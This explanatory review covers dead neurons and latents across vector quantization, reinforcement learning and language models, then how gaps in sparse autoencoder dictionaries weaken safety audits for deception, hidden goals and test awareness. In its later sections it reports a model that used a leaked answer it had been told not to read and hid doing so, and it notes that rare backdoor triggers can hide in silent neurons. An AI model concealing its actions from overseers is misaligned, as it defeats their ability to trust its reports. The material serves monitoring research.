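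Quality can also stop improving while the number of live units keeps rising, so a plateau does not prove that dead units are limiting quality. *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (2026) compares codebooks of 1,024 to 65,536 entries by the quality of generated faces (a lower score is better). Across that range, a moving-average codebook's utilization fell from 82% to 41%, but its live entries rose from about 840 to 26,900, while the score went from 24.1 to 24.7. An FSQ grid stopped improving at 16,384 entries, although its utilization was at least 97% at every size. In the speech codec *UMelCodec* (2026), doubling the codebook from 8,192 entries added about 40% more live ones and slightly lowered the quality. Plotting quality against live units as well as total units would distinguish these cases from the SimVQ one.

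### A distance that dead units inflated

Late in the training of a classifier, its last-layer outputs for images of the same class converge on a single point, and the points for different classes become equally far apart. This is called neural collapse. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, published in November, asked whether the pattern of correlations between units changes as well. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons on four sets of images, ten times each, and measured the distance between two classes as follows:

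1. For each class, compute the correlation between every pair of neurons over the images of that class, ignoring the sign.
2. Treat the correlations as the strengths of links between neurons, and keep the strongest set of links that connects all the neurons without loops. This leaves 4,095 links.
3. Sort the link strengths of each class, subtract one sorted list from the other, and average the squared differences.

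In the last hidden layer, this distance rose late in training on all four datasets. That would suggest that the classes were organized in increasingly different ways.

Neurons that were silent for a whole class inflated the distance. If a neuron outputs zero for every image of a class, its correlations are undefined, and the researchers set them to zero. In an invented example with four neurons, all are active in class A, and the three links each have a strength of 0.8. In class B one neuron is silent, so the strengths are 0, 0.8 and 0.8. The distance is 0.64/3, or about 0.21, even though the neurons active in both classes are connected in the same way.

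By the end of training, 24–56% of the layer's neurons were silent for the average class. Most of these neurons were active for other classes, so they still received gradients, and a count of neurons silent across the whole dataset would not have included them. Across pairs of classes, the rank correlation between the distance and the difference in the number of silent neurons reached 0.94 to 0.99.

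Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto then repeated the measurement with only the neurons that were silent for fewer than 20% of the classes.

| Dataset | Silent for the average class | Final distance relative to initial, all neurons | The same, after correction | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2,577 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 29% | 12 | 5.9 | 2,232 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24% | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2,624 |
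| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 5.3 | 11 | 161 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the overall increase almost disappears after the correction. The corrected distance still rises late in training, but this follows a sharp fall in the middle and only brings it back up. The CIFAR-100 figure is based on only 161 neurons. The correction had much less effect on a separate finding, that the correlations also become less consistent within each class. On MNIST, for example, the increase in inconsistency went from 81-fold to 63-fold.

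The researchers show that silent neurons inflated the distance. They also conclude that something beyond silent neurons drives the late rise, but this conclusion is less secure. With ten classes, a neuron that is silent for one class still passes the 20% rule. Even after the correction, the rank correlation with the difference in silent neurons was 0.95 or more on at least two datasets. A stricter test would compare each pair of classes using only the neurons active in both. Neural collapse may also silence neurons for whole classes, in which case the silence is part of what the researchers set out to study.

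### When a plateau is a failure of training

If a model stops improving, either its architecture cannot represent a better solution or training has failed to find one. The ten-layer networks that collapsed to a constant instead of learning the absolute value are a simple case of failed training, because networks of that shape can represent the function exactly. For larger models, the best evidence of failed training is that the model improves after a change that does not enlarge the set of functions it can represent.

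Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, made such a change and in the process withdrew an earlier conclusion. The agents learn Atari games, but their first layers (the encoder) keep their random initial weights. In an earlier study, the number of live units in the next layer, out of 64, varied by game, and Norton took it as a measure of each game's complexity.

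The new experiments suggest that the number of live units depends on the ratio of the average input's size to how much inputs vary, which Simon and colleagues call γ. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, so its ratio is about 28, compared with 2.9 for Breakout. In the clearest case shown, Norton subtracted the average Pong screen from every screen, which lowered the ratio to below 0.8. With the same six encoders, the number of live units rose from 3–6 to 59–63. Because the number changed this much while the game stayed the same, it cannot be a measure of the game's complexity.

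The same change overturned an impression about what the agents could learn. On unaltered screens, none of the six reached a training score of 18 (the maximum is 21) in 50 million steps. With the average subtracted, all did so within 5 million, about as fast as agents whose encoders were trained on unaltered screens. Norton also tried shifting the encoder's outputs by a constant. This adds no new functions, because the biases of the next layer can absorb the shift:

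w · (x − m) + b = w · x + (b − w · m)

The plateau was a failure of training, since all six agents reached a score of 0 within 25 million steps when a shift lowered the ratio. Five of the six had not reached that score after 50 million steps without the shift.

The experiments can't show whether the dead units caused this, because the shift changed the inputs as well as the number of live units. In Norton's earlier study, Pong agents with only 3 to 8 live units reached expert play after 100 to 200 million steps, so dead units did not prevent them from learning the game. In Breakout, agents had 9 to 26 live units on ordinary screens and 30 to 37 once Norton subtracted the average screen. Average training scores were still only 21 to 24, compared with about 220 to 240 for agents with trained encoders. Random features may be inadequate for Breakout, or the average that remained after the subtraction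 may still have been too large.

Other work on agents also distinguishes limits of training from limits of the network. ReDo prevented the collapse of Atari agents that made many updates per step of play, which suggests the network's capacity did not cause the collapse. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large, fully connected agents accumulated dormant neurons and their gradients collapsed, while equally large networks with many connections removed kept learning. The fully connected agents probably failed to scale because of training, but dormancy may not be the only reason, since removing connections also changes other things.

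A high count of dead units can also wrongly suggest that a network has lost its ability to learn. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* describes a network that learned 500 versions of a digit-recognition task. Limiting the size of each neuron's weights stopped the network from losing its ability to learn, even though 91.3% of the units in its first hidden layer were dead at the end.

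### What a language model's score leaves out

A benchmark score can be accurate even if the model has dead units. The idle neurons in Laguna-XS.2 were also idle during its tests, so anyone who uses the published weights gets the model that was tested. But dead units cast doubt on broader claims, such as that this level of performance requires 33.4 billion parameters or that the architecture can do no better. Scores from one of the collapsed runs of Trinity Large would have been accurate for that checkpoint but a poor guide to the design. Eliminating dead units does not necessarily raise scores, however. In the Aurora experiments, one of the optimizers that eliminated dead neurons produced average test scores no better than Muon's.

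In one clear example from post-training, a model's score misrepresents its potential, although dead units are not the cause. Developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, varied the fine-tuning stage for a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's average score on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

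| First stage | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes through the examples | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then repair | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The model with the best score before reinforcement learning had the worst score after it, so choosing a starting point by test score would have meant picking the wrong one. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence and to weights that had moved too far. Their repair averages the weights with those of the original model, then restores the neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions. These neurons are highly active, whereas ReDo resets dormant ones. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, so the neuron resets added little.

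Other post-training studies have not tied a loss of capability to dead units either. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), dormant neurons accumulated in two models with about 3 billion parameters as they trained repeatedly on the same data. Periodic resets reduced dormancy and improved performance, but they also stopped the weights from drifting, which may explain the improvement. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can shrink the range of problems a model can solve, and attributes this to interference, in which learning some problems makes the model worse at others.

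Long pretraining can also reduce a language model's later ability to learn. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per turn. After each full rotation, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, but the slowdown began later in larger models. The fitted curve puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, but both figures are extrapolations well beyond the sizes tested. Three small models also slowed down when the languages were mixed throughout training, so the slowdown does not require abrupt changes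 of task.

Dormant neurons explain the loss of learning ability only in part, if at all. More than 95% of the neurons in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% of those in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more of its learning ability than either, even though its share of dormant neurons did not rise after the fifth rotation. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used GELU and a relative threshold, so many of the dormant neurons may still have been learning.

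Another possible case comes from *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026), which measures how much new factual information a transformer can store after earlier training. Even when the researchers trained the whole model, it no longer reached about 3.6 bits per parameter, and they suggest lost learning ability as a possible reason. Dead units may have contributed, but this is only a conjecture. Researchers could test it by training the old network and a freshly initialized one on the same new task with the same budget, then subtracting the fresh network's loss from the old one's, which is how Klein and colleagues define lost learning ability. Training a third network, identical to the old one except for revived dead units, would show how much of the difference those units account for.

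## Whether unnoticed dead units distort conclusions about safety

Safety researchers sometimes look inside a language model for signs that it is deceiving people, has noticed it is being tested, or has a hidden goal. One method is to check which latents of a sparse autoencoder are active while the model runs. If much of the dictionary is dead, the concept they are looking for may have no latent, so failing to find it would be weak evidence that it is absent from the model. This worry is reasonable but remains a conjecture, because none of the studies and safety assessments below documents a safety conclusion that changed after someone counted or revived dead units.

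### From a silent dictionary to a safety claim

The most ambitious plan is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. An Alignment Forum post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts that this is a good strategy if models don't consist of a definite list of features. A more modest audit relies on the following argument:

1. If the model were using a concept such as "deceive the user", the dictionary would have a latent for it.
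2. That latent would be active in the tests.
3. The auditors would recognize what it stands for.
4. They saw no such latent active, so the model was not using the concept.

Dead latents threaten the first step. To see how much this matters, let p be the auditors' estimate, before the search, of the probability that the model uses the concept. Let c be the probability that the search detects the concept if the model does use it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after a negative result is

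p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If p is 20%, a search that detects 95% of cases lowers the probability to 1.2%. A search that detects half of cases lowers it to 11%, and one that detects a tenth lowers it only to 18%. The search succeeds only if all of the first three steps hold, so c can be low even if each step is fairly reliable. For example, if the steps have chances of 60%, 90% and 90%, c is 49%.

The share of live latents is not an estimate of c, because a dead latent does not mean that a particular concept is missing. One or more live latents may represent that concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had the highest share of dead latents but also the best coverage of concepts, and it still had about 12 million live latents, more than the other two combined.

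Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of a deception feature, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. A model that can summarize a spy novel presumably represents deception somehow, so if auditors find no latent for it, the most likely explanation is a gap in the dictionary. Auditors have stronger evidence against deception if a latent known to respond to it stayed inactive while the model did the task.

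### How many concepts have a latent

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage by giving the model a prompt that named a concept, such as a physicist, and taking the five most active latents on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically described the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but the researchers found in the largest dictionary latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

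They then compared coverage with how often a concept appears in text, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens.

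This relationship gives a rough idea of what the dictionary missed because of its dead latents. If all 34 million latents had been live and had followed the same pattern, the threshold would have fallen to about one in 34 million. Concepts with frequencies between that threshold and the actual one would have been the most likely to gain a latent. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably still have had no latent, since the dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include it.

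Safety concepts are hard to place on this scale. Researchers can count mentions of "beryllium" by searching for the word, but they can't search this way for passages in which a speaker hides a goal, because no single word marks them.

A dictionary can represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. Similarly, a model's plan to mislead someone might appear as a combination of latents for secrecy, planning and other people's beliefs. The reconstruction would contain the information, but auditors who looked only for a latent labelled "deception" would miss it.

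Auditors can also overlook a live latent because its label is incomplete. Zhang and Wang describe a latent that fires on two unrelated triggers, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither, so it usually can't test the label. If one of the triggers were deception and the label described only the other, auditors would overlook the latent even though it fired on deception.

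### The effect of training data and random seed

A dictionary's training data can determine whether it has a clear latent for a safety-relevant concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 interim report, compares two autoencoders for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one was trained on the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other on chatbot conversations.

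The researchers tested how well a few latents from each dictionary could reproduce the model's "refusal direction". This direction is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, so it can be computed without an autoencoder. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to do better than a single latent from the chat dictionary. One of the web-text dictionary's three most relevant latents fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

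The problem was hard to see from ordinary quality measures. On chat data, the web-text dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat dictionary 81%. The researchers suspect that harmful requests are too rare in web text for the dictionary to learn a separate latent for them. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* covers one small model, with one autoencoder per dataset, so some of the difference between the dictionaries could be due to chance. But it shows that auditors might not find a clear refusal latent in a model that refuses requests, whether or not any latents are dead.

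Chance also has a large effect. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched latents across the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using dictionary entries. A feature counted as shared if both methods chose the same pair and both similarities were at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 30% of features with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

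Dead latents alone can't explain the mismatches between the two dictionaries, because many of the unshared latents fired on recognizable patterns. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. On average, though, shared latents were easier to interpret, and the latents that fired least often tended to have no counterpart.

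Many latents have no counterpart in other runs, even when more dictionaries are trained. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all of eight further runs. Paulo and Belrose trained eight further dictionaries for Pythia and found that about 35% of latents still had no counterpart. Either the model has very many features, or different runs divide the same activity in different ways.

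*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. With suitable training choices, its TopK autoencoders for language models reached a consistency of about 0.80. This figure is the average similarity of matched latents, so it does not directly contradict the 30%. If 60% of pairs were identical and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass a cut-off of 0.7.

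Their artificial data also shows that dictionaries can be complete even when they differ between runs. With 160 latents for 80 true features, a dictionary's latents matched the true features well (0.95) but matched another run's latents less well (0.77), because each run could choose among several good latents for the same feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, both scores were low (0.75 and 0.60). A low score between runs is therefore a warning sign, but it can't show that a particular concept is missing.

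### Other reasons a concept can be missing

A dictionary in which every latent is live can still hide a concept. One cause is too strict a limit on how many latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an autoencoder that could use only five latents at a time. It learned latents that mixed features, with a reconstruction error of 2.73. A dictionary of the true features had a higher error under the same limit, 4.88, so training favoured the wrong dictionary.

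The mixing follows correlations in the data, so a latent picks up a positive component of features that often occur with its own and a negative component of features that rarely do. If deception seldom appears alongside computer code in the training text, a deception latent might respond more weakly when a model deceives someone while coding. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too few active latents. If they are right, mixing may affect more audits than dead latents do, and counting dead latents would not reveal it.

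Absorption can keep a latent off in cases where auditors expect it to fire. A latent for words beginning with L may stay off for "lion" because the latent for "lion" already covers the first letter. A general deception latent might stay off when a model fakes test results if the dictionary has a separate latent for faking results. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) traces this behaviour to the training objective. In an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no latent is active only when a certain other latent is active. A general concept and a special case of it break this rule, because the special case occurs only when the general concept does, so training rearranges their latents even if the model represents both concepts.

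Dorrell also checked real autoencoders against the conditions an ideal dictionary must meet. The autoencoders passed on their own training data but failed more often as the data became less similar to it. This matters for audits because a staged scenario about shutting down an AI system may be quite unlike the text the dictionary was trained on.

The dictionary does not capture some of the model's activity. The reconstructions in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was unexplained. Much of the unexplained variance may be unimportant, but a concept can affect behaviour while accounting for very little variance. A dictionary for one layer can also miss a concept that the model uses only in other layers.

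Probes avoid most of these problems. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept directly from the model's activations, so dead latents can't affect it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with autoencoder latents for Gemma 2 at detecting whether the model represents a question as answerable. Probes did better on the kind of question they were trained on, while latents transferred inconsistently to other kinds. But a probe can only detect a concept that researchers have already thought of, and it may detect information that the model never uses. The two methods work best as checks on each other. If a probe finds a concept and no latent does, the dictionary probably has a gap.

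### What recent safety assessments rely on

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Staff chose latents for a list of concepts, including deception, test awareness and cheating on tasks, and recorded their strongest activation on samples from the model's training. They flagged samples whose activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set, grouped them, and read the most worrying ones. In one, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired as the model searched for files that would show how its work would be graded.

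Dead latents can only cause the monitoring to miss other cases. They don't undermine a finding like this, because the latent fired and people could read what the model did. Anthropic's description of the method does not include the number of dead latents or how often the chosen latents detect known examples of each concept.

One passage does treat inactive features as evidence. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It then used the answer and hid that it had done so. Anthropic notes that "no concerning features were active" during the search itself and takes this as a sign that the leak was an accident.

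The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Latents for cheating fired strongly in this transcript as soon as the answer appeared, so the dictionary had live latents for closely related concepts. But it may have no latent for planning to obtain an answer, which is different from noticing a leaked one. Some independent evidence also came from a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to describe activations in words. Its description of the later steps included "I accidentally saw the answer", though Anthropic cautions that these descriptions can contain invented details.

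Other parts of the assessment do not depend on the dictionary. Anthropic used the verbal descriptions and a probe to measure test awareness in its behavioural audits. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%. The 83.0% is a negative finding, and its main weakness is that the descriptions may be unreliable. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with them.

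Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested and repeated the audits. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately but stayed below that of two earlier Claude models. The researchers obtained this representation by comparing activations on pairs of prompts, so dead latents could not have affected the result.

Later documents also rely on more than interpretability. In its June 2026 summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports behavioural tests alongside an interpretability finding that the model is aware when its reckless actions break rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. They concern earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. A gap in a dictionary could weaken only the last of these.

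The wording of a negative result can still hide its limits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post about the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quotes a scale on which 1 means a state is "absent from the readouts" and 6 or higher means the readouts connect it to something the model did. For test awareness, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher. A score of 1 could mean that the model was unaware of the test or that the tools could not detect its awareness.

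### Removing experts that look idle

Developers who shrink a mixture-of-experts model often delete the experts it uses least, which could remove safety behaviour without lowering ordinary test scores. An expert used mainly for harmful requests would handle very few tokens overall, so it would be among the first deleted. The model might then stop refusing some requests, or other experts might take over with no visible change.

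The two expert-removal tests described earlier can't settle this, because neither measured refusals. Developers could find out by giving the model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after pruning and comparing how often it refuses each kind.

A neuron that looks dead may respond only to a rare trigger. If someone trained a model to misbehave when given a secret phrase, the neurons that detect the phrase could stay inactive for billions of tokens of ordinary text.

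### What a negative finding should report

The most useful figure is the detection rate, c. To estimate it, auditors need transcripts in which the model is known to use the concept. If the search flags 24 of 30 such transcripts, c is about 80%. If it flags all 30, the 3/N rule puts the share of missed cases below about 10%, provided the 30 resemble the cases that worry the auditors.

The detection rate then turns silence into a number. If the search flags none of N independent transcripts, the share in which the model uses the concept is, with 95% confidence, below about

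3 / (cN)

For 1,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.4% if c is 80% but 3% if c is 10%. It cannot be calculated without an estimate of c.

A report should also give the details that readers need to judge whether the detection rate applies:

- **The dictionary.** The number of live latents, the rule for counting a latent as dead, the training data, the layer, and the average number of active latents.
- **Fit to the audit.** The share of variance that the dictionary explains on the audit transcripts themselves, since the figure for its training data may be higher.
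- **The search.** Which latents the auditors watched, how they chose and tested the labels, what level of activation counted as a detection, and how often harmless transcripts exceeded it.
- **Other methods.** Whether a probe or a second dictionary with a different seed gave the same result. Song and colleagues recommend that developers of shared autoencoders report consistency between runs, and that researchers who don't measure it list this as a limitation.

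Researchers can easily collect examples of refusal, but examples of hidden goals are hard to collect because nobody knows which models have them. They could train a model to have a hidden goal and ask auditors who don't know the goal to look for it. But the detection rate might overstate how often auditors would find a goal that arose by itself, because a planted goal may be easier to find.
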